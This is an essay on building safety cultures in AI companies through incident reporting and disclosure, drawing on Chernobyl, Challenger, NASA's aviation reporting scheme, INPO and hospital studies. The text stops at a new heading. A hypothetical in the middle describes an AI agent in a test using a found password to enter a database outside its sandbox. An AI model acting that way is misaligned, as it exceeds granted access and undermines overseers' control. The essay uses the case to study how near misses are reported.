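# Building a culture of safety through transparency in AI companies and research communities

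## What is a safety culture, and how does transparency serve it?

A safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that determines whether people in an organisation or profession notice hazards, report them and act on them. The idea took shape in nuclear power and has since spread to aviation, medicine and the chemical industry. Some researchers now want to apply it to artificial intelligence. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that anyone who works in information technology will recognise the conditions that preceded older disasters: a habit of "no bad news", a permanent rush and weak internal controls. Their evidence comes from the literature on past accidents, so it shows a resemblance but not how common those conditions are inside AI companies.

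Transparency means making information available to people who can check it. Scrutiny means that those people do check it and are free to reach an unwelcome conclusion. A safety culture needs both, because people can't help fix a hazard they don't know about.

### Where the term comes from

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used the phrase "safety culture" in its review of the accident that year. It used the phrase again in 1988 but did not define it until the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), known as INSAG-4.

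The phrase is slightly older. In *Taming Prometheus*, the sociologist Susan Silbey (2009) traced its use in the press to December 1984, just after the disaster at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. A spokesman for American chemical manufacturers said at the time that the United States had a sense of safety that other countries did not necessarily share. Eight months later, a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia had a similar accident.

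The advisory group defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear plant safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance". The IAEA later widened the definition. Its 2016 wording, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), covers "protection and safety" in general.

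The group thought neither good rules nor good people were enough on their own. Staff can follow a rule mechanically, so managers have to build a framework and staff have to respond to it with a questioning attitude. Safety must override the production schedule when the two conflict, and pay must not reward output alone. Managers should treat mistakes as experience to learn from. They should still discipline gross negligence, but never in a way that teaches people to hide their errors. Researchers should also watch for misuse of their work. The group expected everyone to answer "But this is what we do already", so it attached a list of questions that an organisation could use to examine itself.

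The definition calls for attention in proportion to "significance", which presupposes that people agree on what is significant. Silbey cites Constance Perin, who studied four nuclear plants and called that judgement the crux of the problem. Nuclear engineers at least agree that a reactor core must not melt, but AI researchers have no such common ground. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about disasters from hypothetical future systems as a distraction from the harms of real ones, while other researchers put those disasters first. A laboratory could therefore be honest and attentive by its own standards and still neglect what its critics fear most.

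### The parts of an informed culture

The psychologist James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, complained that the IAEA definition describes an ideal but not how to reach it. His own answer starts with an organisation's practices, because managers can change those fairly predictably, whereas nobody can change adults' values according to a plan.

For Reason, the most important practice is gathering information. People forget to be afraid after a long run without accidents, and the remedy is a steady supply of data from incidents, routine checks and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). Reason uses the term *informed culture* for one in which the people who manage and operate a system have current knowledge of what makes it safe or unsafe, and he treats this as more or less the same thing as a safety culture. An informed culture has four components.

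The first is a *reporting culture*, in which people are prepared to report their own errors and near misses. Their willingness depends on how the organisation handles blame, so Reason adds a *just culture*, in which people can report honest mistakes safely and everyone knows where unacceptable behaviour begins. He rejects a blanket amnesty because workers generally know which colleagues are reckless and lose respect for a system that lets those colleagues off. To judge whether an act deserves blame, he borrows a test from Neil Johnston, a writer on aviation safety. If someone else with the same training, in the same position and seeing events as they unfolded, would probably have done the same, blame serves no purpose. Reason suggests, from experience and not from a count, that perhaps 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts are blameless.

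In a *flexible culture*, authority passes to whoever knows most when trouble comes. Researchers aboard an American aircraft carrier saw this when about 70 of its 90 aircraft were out on missions. Senior non-commissioned officers advised commanders and guided lieutenants, and authority followed rank again once the pace slowed. In a *learning culture*, finally, people are able to draw the right conclusions from the information they have and willing to make large changes when needed.

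Reason notes that in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident varied by a factor of 42 across the world's airlines, from 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 11 million, although airlines fly much the same aircraft with similarly trained crews. He infers by elimination that safety culture accounts for most of the gap. He grants that national and company resources also contribute, but he does not measure how much.

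### Upward, sideways and outward

Information about a hazard can travel upward, as when a tester tells a manager and the manager tells the board. It can travel sideways between organisations that run related risks, such as two rival companies, or the designer of a machine and its operator. It can also travel outward to the public, including journalists, academics and customers.

The IAEA group asked staff to report flaws in their own work to help others avoid them. It asked governments to promote international exchange and remove commercial or political obstacles to it. It asked senior management to publicly declare its commitment to safety, show a willingness to be open, and invite outside examination.

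At Chernobyl, safety information never reached the people who needed it. The operators put their reactor into a dangerously unstable state, but according to *Chernobyl*, a retrospective account by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, nobody had told the operating organisation how hazardous that type of reactor was at low power. No one had written the vital operating rules on this point, so the operators had not broken them.

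Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, have their own ways of sharing safety information with outsiders. A *system card* is a developer's report on one model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, published around the model's release. A *safety framework* is a developer's standing policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. An *independent evaluator* is an outside organisation that assesses a developer's models or safety practices.

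### From noticing to learning

Disclosure makes people safer only when it sets off a series of steps, any of which can fail: someone notices a hazard and reports it, someone with authority listens, the organisation works out the cause and changes its practice, and others who run the same risk hear about it.

In a hypothetical case, a company is using programming problems to test an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In one run, the agent finds a password in an old log file and uses it to open a database outside the test environment. It reads one table, changes nothing and solves the problem. The incident caused no harm, so it is a near miss.

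The chain may break at once, because the run counts as a success and no one reads the records of successful runs. Or an engineer reads them, but she has seen agents stray out of bounds a dozen times and no longer finds it strange. In her study of the Challenger space shuttle explosion, which Kroll and colleagues draw on, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, where people gradually accept departures from a safety standard because nothing bad has happened yet.

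Suppose the engineer does find it strange. She set up the test environment herself, and the password was there because she forgot to clear the file, so reporting the event means admitting her own mistake. Reason lists what keeps people in this position quiet, including the extra work, the suspicion that no good will come of reporting and, above all, a lack of trust and the fear of reprisals.

She reports it anyway, to a manager who has a release in nine days. The manager thanks her and records the problem as a configuration slip. Silbey describes this pattern in other industries, where people low in the hierarchy often have critical information but cannot persuade their superiors that it is credible or relevant.

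If the manager does order a review, the reviewer may stop at the first cause found, the engineer. Someone deletes the password, reminds her of the rules and closes the case. Kroll and colleagues, drawing on safety science, hold that accidents usually result from several conditions combined and may have no single root cause. A reviewer who took this view would also ask why a test machine had a route to a live database, why the scoring rewarded a solved problem regardless of the method, and why the schedule left no time to read the logs. Deleting one password would leave those conditions in place for the next agent.

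A better review might recommend disconnecting the test machines from the live network, which would take two weeks. Everyone might agree, yet the job could still be put on a list behind the next release. Reason thought acting was the hardest part of learning, harder than observing, reflecting or planning, because something else always seems more pressing. More reports are also weak evidence of more safety. Reason describes a Swedish study in which an incident-reporting scheme brought in more suggestions from the workforce but no significant fall in accidents. After workers were trained to recognise incidents, injuries became 56 per cent less severe, though accidents were no less frequent.

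Finally, suppose the company does the two weeks' work, and its own agents can no longer get out this way. It tells nobody what happened because its lawyers see the story as a liability. A month later, an agent at a rival company finds a password in a log file there. Sideways disclosure would have warned the rival. Outward disclosure could have helped even earlier, since an outsider who knew about the recommendation could have asked whether anyone had carried it out.

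### Doubts about seeing, and about "culture"

That last hope assumes that outsiders who see a problem will understand it and can do something about it. Ananny and Crawford (2018) challenge this assumption in *Seeing without knowing*. They argue that calls for transparency rely on the idea that observing a system yields insight, and that insight yields the knowledge needed to govern it. Both links are weak. Inspecting the inside of an algorithm does not reveal how it will behave once people and institutions are using it, so Ananny and Crawford want observers to examine the whole system of people and machines. Knowledge without power also changes little. Exposure works largely through shame, and some organisations are immune to it. Companies that trade in personal data, for example, have so far withstood demands for openness.

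Disclosure can even conceal information, because an organisation ordered to open its records can release so much that the damaging page is impossible to find. The company in the invented case could publish the logs of ten thousand test runs, and the stolen password would be about as hard to find as before.

A disclosure should be judged by who receives it, whether they have the skill and time to interpret it, and whether they can make anyone respond. This is not an argument for secrecy. Ananny and Crawford add that full openness can inhibit honest conversation, so transparency in one direction can reduce it in another. An engineer who expects to see her report in a newspaper may leave her own mistake out of it, and some successful reporting schemes in other industries remove names for that reason.

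Silbey objects to how the other half of the phrase, "culture", is used. She counted more than 2,250 articles that mentioned safety culture between 2000 and 2007, up from 570 in the decade before, and found that much of this literature reduced culture to the attitudes of individuals, often those with the least authority. Her main example is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP had relied on personal injury rates, which covered accidents such as workers' slips and falls, and wrongly took their improvement as a sign that it was controlling the risks from its plant design and management. After the explosion, BP named worker fatigue among the root causes. An independent panel traced the fatigue to management, which had met its production needs with routine overtime instead of hiring more people.

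The IAEA group would have agreed with the panel. It wrote that safety culture flows down from the actions of senior management, so a company that blames the culture of its workforce has misread the idea. Silbey raises another problem that the group answers less easily. The group recommends strong lines of authority, but she argues that this same hierarchy stops people from speaking frankly about hazards, and that advocates of safety culture hardly mention power or conflicting interests. In the invented case, the engineer and the manager both want a safe agent, but only the manager has a release date to meet, and he decides what goes to the back of the list.

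## How did aviation, nuclear power and medicine get people to report problems?

### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, tried to stop the next morning's launch of Challenger. Forecasters expected the temperature at Cape Canaveral to fall well below freezing overnight. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the booster segments against hot gas, and cold rubber is stiff and slow to seal. In a telephone conference with NASA, the engineers advised against launching with the joints colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers criticized their reasoning. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, then overruled their engineers and told NASA to go ahead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven of its crew died.

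When Diane Vaughan began the research for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she expected to find something like managers knowingly gambling with the crew's lives, but the documents convinced her that the people involved had mostly kept to NASA's rules. Hot gas first eroded an O-ring in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, although the design allowed for no erosion. Engineers studied the damage, decided that the ring still had some margin and that a second ring stood behind it, and cleared the next flight. When more eroded rings came back, they compared the damage with what they had already accepted. By 1985 they were accepting damage that would have alarmed them in 1981. They reached that point through small decisions, each with its reasons on file, and Vaughan based her idea of the normalisation of deviance on this history.

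Her other main idea, *structural secrecy*, explains why nobody outside the group stepped in, without assuming that anyone concealed anything. Large organisations divide their work among specialists, and others rarely have the time or knowledge to question it. Reports also get shorter on their way up. NASA's senior managers saw charts that listed O-ring erosion as one of a great many accepted risks, and the officials who gave final approval never heard about the telephone conference.

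Even the engineers had not put all their own evidence together. They argued mainly from flights with damaged rings, and those flights alone showed no clear link between damage and temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights with undamaged rings. Rings were damaged on all four launches with joints at 63°F or below, but on three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

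Allan McDonald, the Thiokol manager who refused to sign the launch approval, gave the managers less credit than Vaughan does and put more weight on pressure from NASA and his own superiors. Kroll and colleagues agree with him on this point. They think Challenger shows that freedom to speak up is not enough, since the engineers spoke up repeatedly without changing the decision. Dissenters also need protected channels, standing and some real power over the decision. Appointing an official critic is a poor substitute, because experiments show that a team member who plays devil's advocate has little effect if colleagues know it is only a role.

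The same paper describes a more recent case, Silicon Valley Bank. A stress test by the bank's risk department showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and the department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after years of accepting that pieces of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the craft. Vaughan's book had been in print for seven years by then, but her explanation alone could not get warnings to someone who could act on them. A reporting scheme has to do that, by taking warnings past the people who have grown used to the problem.

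### How the aviation scheme works

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington at night misunderstood a controller's clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. They reported the incident through United's new internal reporting programme, and United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone aboard. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* traces the idea of a national reporting scheme to this failure to pass a warning between airlines.

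The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It soon realised that pilots would not report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so it asked NASA to collect the reports. NASA had no power to punish anyone, and its researchers wanted data on human error. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for most of it, and a committee from across the industry advises NASA on running it. NASA credits much of the system's acceptance to the committee's members, who promoted it to their unions and associations.

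Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and drops below her assigned altitude, but nobody is hurt. She reports this to NASA on a form with a strip at the top for her name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. If it describes a hazard that could affect others, they send an alert without names to whoever can fix it. An analyst may phone the pilot to clarify a detail. NASA then removes everything that could identify her or anyone else in the report, returns the strip to her as a receipt, and destroys the original report. It may add the anonymous version to a database that anyone can search.

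The strip matters because of the bargain in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA promises not to ask NASA for reports or use them to punish anyone. It may still learn about the lost altitude from another source, such as a controller, and it may still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
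- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that she was unqualified to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

These conditions turn Reason's just culture into rules that a pilot can check before she writes anything, so she knows where the protection ends. The scheme excludes accidents and crimes, and NASA tells people not to send such reports. If one arrives anyway, NASA forwards it with the name attached. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA. The scheme therefore collects near misses and minor errors. The FAA says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

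NASA's reporting scheme received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), and NASA had sent more than 8,150 alerts. NASA cannot order anyone to act on the alerts. Charles Billings, one of the scheme's founders, found that the FAA and others had replied to 108 of the first 130, and that action was under way on 70. The fixes are often small. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport replied that a stretch of pavement met the standards, but that the airport would enlarge the painted "X" there and move it closer to the runway edge because pilots might miss it in bad weather.

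NASA says its reporting scheme contributed to several large changes, including the 1981 rule that bars crews from non-essential activity at critical stages of a flight, but it concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the scheme has prevented. It also warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong. The scheme's record is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes under the right terms, but much weaker evidence of how many lives those reports save.

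NASA argues that airlines' own reporting schemes are useful but cannot replace a national one. Staff may tell their airline things they would not tell a national body, and the airline can tailor the remedy. But fear of liability can distort an internal investigation, managers may suppress a report that makes the company look bad, and other airlines do not learn from what is reported. Most airlines with their own schemes now support sharing their data with NASA's scheme.

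### Peer pressure in nuclear power

The accident at Three Mile Island also followed an ignored warning. In March 1979 a relief valve at this Pennsylvania plant stuck open, the operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core of one reactor partly melted. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake, at low power and without serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned his colleagues about it, but nobody passed the warning to the operators in Pennsylvania.

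The utilities that owned American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the same year as the Three Mile Island accident. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, argues that the utilities agreed to police one another because each depended on the others' safety. The public did not distinguish between a careful utility and a careless one, so another bad accident anywhere could close every plant in the country.

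The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant every year or two. Some of its members are experienced staff on loan from other utilities, who know what a well-run control room looks like and take good ideas back to their own plants. The team watches people work, interviews them and writes a report for the plant's management. INPO also rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps reports and ratings from the public so that staff will talk frankly and managers will not fight every criticism.

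The ratings are shared within the industry. Rees describes closed meetings at which INPO's president showed the chief executives how every plant had scored. The leaders of the best plants received congratulations, and those at the bottom had to explain themselves in front of the people whose opinion they valued most. Silbey objected that safety culture leaves out power, but these meetings put pressure on the chief executives, who had the most power in their companies.

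Nuclear utilities also have financial reasons to care about safety at their own plants and at each other's. They own a mutual insurance company that covers damage to their plants. It requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad inspection can cost a utility money before anything has broken. Under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner can be required to help pay for harm to the public from an accident at another company's plant.

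Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that peers needed a regulator behind them. INPO criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut it down after finding that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO's president then took his criticism to the company's board, and its top executives soon left. Chief executives listened to INPO partly because the alternative was a regulator that could shut down their plants.

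Because INPO's reports are secret, the public has to rely on the industry's account of what inspectors find. A campaign group called the Critical Mass Energy Project sued for INPO reports that the commission held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the commission withhold them. INPO argued that utilities would stop being candid if the reports came out, which may well be true. Peer inspection can also miss problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity almost through the reactor's steel lid. INPO and the regulator had both missed it for a long time.

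Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply during the 1980s. But the commission also tightened its rules in those years, so nobody can say with confidence how much of the improvement INPO caused.

### What hospital reports miss

Hospitals copied the idea of incident reporting from aviation. They also have a count of what staff did not report, which aviation and nuclear power mostly lack. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), an internal watchdog, started from patients' medical records instead of incident reports. It used a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. Nurses and medical coders screened the records for signs of possible harm. Physicians then reviewed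 the flagged records and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, whether or not anyone had made an error.

The inspectors asked each hospital whether its reporting system had recorded the event, and 189 hospitals replied about 293 events. Every hospital had a system, but staff had reported 40 of the events, an estimated 14 per cent. They had reported two of the 18 most serious events, which ended in death or permanent disability. The unreported events included four deaths from bleeding after treatment with blood-thinning drugs.

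The inspectors also asked administrators why events went unreported. For 62 per cent of all the events, the administrators said that staff had not thought there was anything to report, often because there was no obvious error, the harm was a recognised side effect, or such things happened all the time. Another 25 per cent were of a kind that staff usually did report, and for these the administrators blamed lack of time or an assumption that a colleague would do it. Staff had reported every patient fall but only 1 of 17 harms connected with catheters. A fall is sudden and everyone agrees that it should not happen, but staff see infected catheters so often that, like the eroded O-ring, they no longer seem unusual.

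Administrators gave these explanations, and they were guessing at what their staff had thought. The 14 per cent capture rate may also be somewhat too low, because the inspectors asked two years after the events, and hospitals may have lost records or withheld them for fear of lawsuits. Neither problem seems large enough for the true rate to be above half.

Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed a policy after only five. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* found that only 1 per cent of harm events reached state reporting systems, mostly because the hospitals' own systems had never picked them up. Even when the law requires disclosure to a regulator, an organisation cannot report events it has not noticed.

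A later study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found a better but still poor result. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the figures. The inspectors obtained answers about 266 harm events among patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals had missed 49 per cent of these events, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16 per cent. Only 94 events had definitely entered a hospital's systems. The inspectors could tell what followed in 48 of those cases, and hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. The two studies do not measure quite the same thing, because the second also counted other kinds of surveillance. Reviews of medical records flagged more than half of the captured events, so part of the apparent progress may come from people looking for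 harm instead of waiting for reports.

The hospital studies show that an organisation can have a reporting system and still not learn about most of what is going wrong. These numbers don't show that pilots report errors more reliably than nurses, because nobody has reviewed a random sample of flights in the same way to see how many errors were never reported to NASA.

### Which of these conditions does AI share?

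David Manheim, a researcher on risks from AI, thinks a safety culture is worth having because audits and standards turn into box-ticking where nobody cares about the result (*Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, 2023). He also thinks AI is badly placed to develop one, because its habits come from universities, where few people consider the risks of their work, and from start-ups that pride themselves on speed. Kroll and colleagues are more optimistic about comparing AI with other fields, though not about the AI industry. They see AI as another complex system of people and machines, with few problems that are new to safety science.

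Their best evidence comes from software itself. Large internet companies keep their services running with a discipline called site reliability engineering. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate over a period. If a service uses up its budget, the reliability engineers can hold back new features until it is stable again. Executives can usually overrule them, but doing so is embarrassing and requires a written review. Staff also routinely write "postmortems" to learn from failures. So software companies can make reporting bad news normal and delay a launch over it. They have done this mostly for failures that immediately hurt the company, such as outages and lost data. Kroll and colleagues expect such commitments to hold where safety serves a firm's long-term interest, and think regulation has to supply the pressure where it does not.

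The first difficulty Manheim identifies is the lack of common ground about risk, which also makes the IAEA's definition hard to apply to AI. The aviation scheme suggests that reporting can begin with less agreement than he supposes. A pilot can report that she left her assigned altitude without having a theory of accidents, as long as she knows what the altitude was. An AI company could similarly list the systems an agent may access. Any access outside that list would then be reportable, whatever the engineer believes about the long-term dangers of AI.

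Incident reporting fails when a system works as specified but still causes harm. Kroll and colleagues describe a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It estimated how ill people were from how much their treatment had cost. Black patients had received less care for the same illnesses, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias and still missed it. Nobody could have filed an incident report, because the program was working as specified. Outside researchers with access to the data had to find the problem, much as reviewers with medical records had to find the harm in hospitals.

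A second difficulty, according to Manheim, is that many AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on strangers. People pay attention to dangers that could hurt them, as pilots do because they are on board the aircraft, so checklists and drills work less well for these AI risks. The problem is smaller for some risks, such as an agent straying out of a test environment, because the agent leaves a log and staff can practise reading those logs every week.

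Licensing is a less obvious difference. The FAA can encourage pilots to report problems by offering not to suspend the licences they need to work. AI researchers need no licence, so no agency can make them the same offer. Their current and former employers can fire or sue them, and a regulator's promise of leniency doesn't protect them from either. An AI scheme would need some other protection, in law or in employment contracts. Kroll and colleagues point out that the best AI researchers, unlike most reactor operators, can easily find another job, and that they do leave firms they think are careless. But this helps only the people whom rivals want to hire, and outsiders learn little from a resignation about what went wrong.

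The common fate of the nuclear utilities would be the hardest condition to reproduce in AI. Manheim observes that airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals understand that a safety failure can bring everything to a halt, and he does not see AI companies putting safety ahead of profit in that way. Kroll and colleagues call the recognition of a shared fate "at best, uneven" in the technology industry. The utilities could also share their secrets more easily than AI companies could, because most of them held a local monopoly in the 1980s and a plant with a poor rating lost no customers to its neighbour. AI companies sell similar products to the same customers, and they do not pay for each other's accidents. If one of them suffered a disaster, the public might turn against all of them, as it did with nuclear power, or customers might move to another supplier. Executives who expect customers to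 move have little reason to help a rival avoid an accident.

Creating a neutral recipient for reports looks easier than changing how an industry competes, because it takes an institution and a budget. NASA suited the role because it understood the technology, had no power to punish and did not compete with anyone who sent it reports. An AI company in that role would be receiving reports from its competitors, and a regulator would have the power to punish the companies involved. The recipient would also have to protect trade secrets. A report about a missed altitude contains nothing valuable to another airline, but a detailed account of how an AI agent misbehaved could reveal how its developer trained it. Removing an engineer's name from a report would not be enough to protect her if only one company could have built the system she describes.

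## Does education prepare AI researchers to notice and disclose harm?

The hospital staff who left harm unreported often did so because it looked routine to them. People learn what to treat as routine well before their first job, from what their teachers say, spend time on and grade.

Few studies follow AI researchers through their training. Most of the evidence comes from engineering and computing students, some of whom go on to build AI systems, and most of it concerns what they know or say they believe rather than how they later act. A student may know that her profession's code requires her to report a danger, and intend to do so, but still say nothing when the person responsible is her manager. A short questionnaire can measure her knowledge and intentions, but studying her conduct would mean waiting years and getting access to a workplace that researchers can seldom enter.

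### What engineering students come to care about

In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech followed 326 engineering students from their first year until 18 months after graduation. More than half attended the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the rest attended the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, Olin College and Smith College. Silbey, the critic of safety-culture research, belonged to the group that collected the data. The survey asked students how important professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines were to a successful career. It also asked how much they personally cared about goals such as improving society and helping people in need.

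*Trained to Disengage?* (Cech, 2010), an earlier version of the analysis, reports the average ratings that 245 students who started in 2003 gave the three items on a scale from 1 to 5. Their rating of professional and ethical responsibilities slipped only from 4.31 in their first year to 4.19 two years later. Over the same period, their rating of understanding the consequences of technology fell from 4.39 to 3.94, and their rating of understanding how people use machines fell from 4.28 to 3.55. The students still thought that engineers have ethical duties, but they had come to place less value on the knowledge an engineer needs to notice that something is hurting people.

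Engineering students could have inferred from what their programmes stressed that consequences don't matter, though probably no lecturer told them so. In their third year, they rated how important various subjects were to their programme on a scale from 1 to 4. Foundations in mathematics and science averaged 3.76, ethical and social issues 2.95, and the policy implications of engineering 2.68. Cech calls the result a culture of disengagement, in which engineers see public welfare as tangential to "real" engineering. She links it to the beliefs that engineers should keep social questions out of technical work, that technical skill is worth more than social skill, and that people succeed or fail by their own talent and effort. The last belief matters for disclosure because someone who thinks failure shows a lack of ability has a reason to hide their own failures.

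Cech concludes that the programmes caused the decline, but her design cannot establish that because she had no comparison group of students in other subjects, who may also lose some idealism at that age. Students who thought their programme stressed ethics lost less of their concern, yet her models explain only about 4 to 6 per cent of the variation in how much students changed. She also relied on students' own opinions of what their programme stressed. Students whose opinion of their programme worsened over time ended up with more social concern than average, which Cech reads as resistance. It could equally mean that students who care more are harder to satisfy.

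The decline is better established than its cause. *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, an article Cech co-wrote for The Conversation, reports that graduates did not regain their earlier concern once they started work.

### Do trained engineers speak up?

Cech and Cynthia Finelli, an engineering professor, later studied whether training makes a difference. For *Learning to prioritize the public good* (2024), they asked a representative sample of more than 500 practising American engineers where, if anywhere, they had learned about their responsibilities to the public. Nearly a third had no such training. According to The Conversation, engineers with formal training from their degree were 30 per cent more likely than untrained engineers to have noticed an ethical issue at work, and 52 per cent more likely to have taken action. Training from employers, professional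 societies or other parts of college had comparatively little effect.

This is the closest the research comes to measuring conduct, and the result is encouraging. But the survey relies on what engineers remember doing, and people who care about public welfare may be more likely both to remember an old ethics lecture and to act on a problem. The 30 per cent is also relative. Only a little over a quarter of the engineers had encountered a worrying situation at work, so the gap in noticing is probably less than ten percentage points.

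*Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning* (Cech and Finelli, 2022) is a smaller study that separates noticing a problem from reporting it. Cech and Finelli recruited 120 engineers through an online work platform and asked them to imagine that their boss was falsifying data about a new phone camera project. Depending on the version, the boss was hiding toxic materials, poor performance on some skin tones, a breach of disability law, or sexual harassment in the team.

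Engineers who had learned about ethical responsibilities as undergraduates were less inclined to call the matter irrelevant to their work, by a full point on a five-point scale. But they were only 0.14 points more comfortable reporting it, a difference that could easily be chance. Training in responsibilities to public welfare was associated with a larger increase in comfort, about half a point, though this fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but the results suggest that an engineer can see a problem and accept that it is her business without being comfortable reporting it.

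### What the courses ask students to do

Universities have usually taught ethics as a separate course. Casey Fiesler, Natalie Garrett and Nathan Beard analysed 115 syllabuses in *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (2020) and found no common curriculum, although many teachers wanted students to learn to spot ethical issues and argue about them. A syllabus records what a teacher intends, so the study cannot show how much students learned.

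Teachers also have to choose which hazards to cover. Columbia University's *Teaching Future Engineers to Question AI* describes a summer class of 32 students who wanted to talk about sentient machines and loss of control. Their teacher, Ansaf Salleb-Aouissi, turned them towards the harm AI already does. Someone teaching a course on AI safety might well have spent the term on the students' questions. Graduates of these two courses would look for different problems, and the lack of common ground among AI researchers may start with such differences in teaching.

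In *Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs*, Cech and Finelli (2025) describe a separate course they built around action. The class meets for two hours a week over seven weeks. Students compare companies' ethics statements with an engineering code and discuss what stops people from acting. They write a newspaper opinion piece of about 750 words on a technology that worries them, giving evidence and answering likely objections. In groups, they plan how they would respond to cases of wrongdoing as whistleblowers, insiders who report wrongdoing outside the normal chain of command, and they learn what legal protection they would have.

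Sixteen students took the pilot in autumn 2024. By the end they worried significantly more about technology's effects on privacy and security, and they wrote that they had learned a good deal. The pilot had no comparison group. Cech and Finelli suspect that a compulsory course would change students more, since volunteers already care. It might also change them less, since about a third of the master's students in a related interview project were dismissive of ethics training, and one said that paying to attend an ethics class would make them "furious".

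The format of that course is a little surprising, because Cech had earlier said in IEEE Spectrum's *Engineering Education May Leave Students Apathetic About Social Issues* that teaching ethics in a single course, apart from the technical content, may be part of the problem. Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme avoids this separation by having philosophers write sessions for ordinary computing courses, so students consider the ethics of a technique while learning to use it. Diane Horton and colleagues used surveys to evaluate a similar programme at the University of Toronto, and reported that students became more interested in ethics and more confident in dealing with it. These changes in attitude may not make students more likely to speak up.

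Frye and Streiner (2026), in *Defining a Successful Engineering Career*, asked 1,675 first-year engineering students in the United States, the Netherlands and China Cech's three career questions, and compared their answers by how they had been taught ethics. Students who had studied ethics as part of a course on another subject had 76 per cent greater odds of giving a higher rating to professional and ethical responsibilities. They also gave higher ratings to understanding the consequences of technology and how people use machines. A dedicated course on technical ethics was associated with higher ratings on only one of the questions, and a general ethics or philosophy course with higher ratings on none.

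Frye and Streiner questioned each student only once, so they cannot show that the teaching changed anyone's mind. Still, if the results only arose because students who already cared about ethics chose to study more of it, those students should have chosen the general ethics course too. A bigger problem is that 62 per cent of the students attended the University of Pittsburgh, whose own modules may account for much of the result. A student's country also made more difference than any form of teaching.

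BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, runs courses in which small groups read and discuss work on severe risks from AI. Fellowships in AI safety work more like apprenticeships. MATS, for example, places new researchers with experienced mentors for a research project lasting a few months. Seeing how a mentor handles an awkward result may teach a fellow more about disclosure than a reading list could. But if the mentor quietly drops experiments that fail, the fellow may learn to do the same. Counting how many alumni go on to work in AI safety would not show which habit they learned, and these programmes select people who already want such work. Later in their careers, researchers get some training from conferences that ask authors to describe possible harms.

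### Does reading a code of ethics help?

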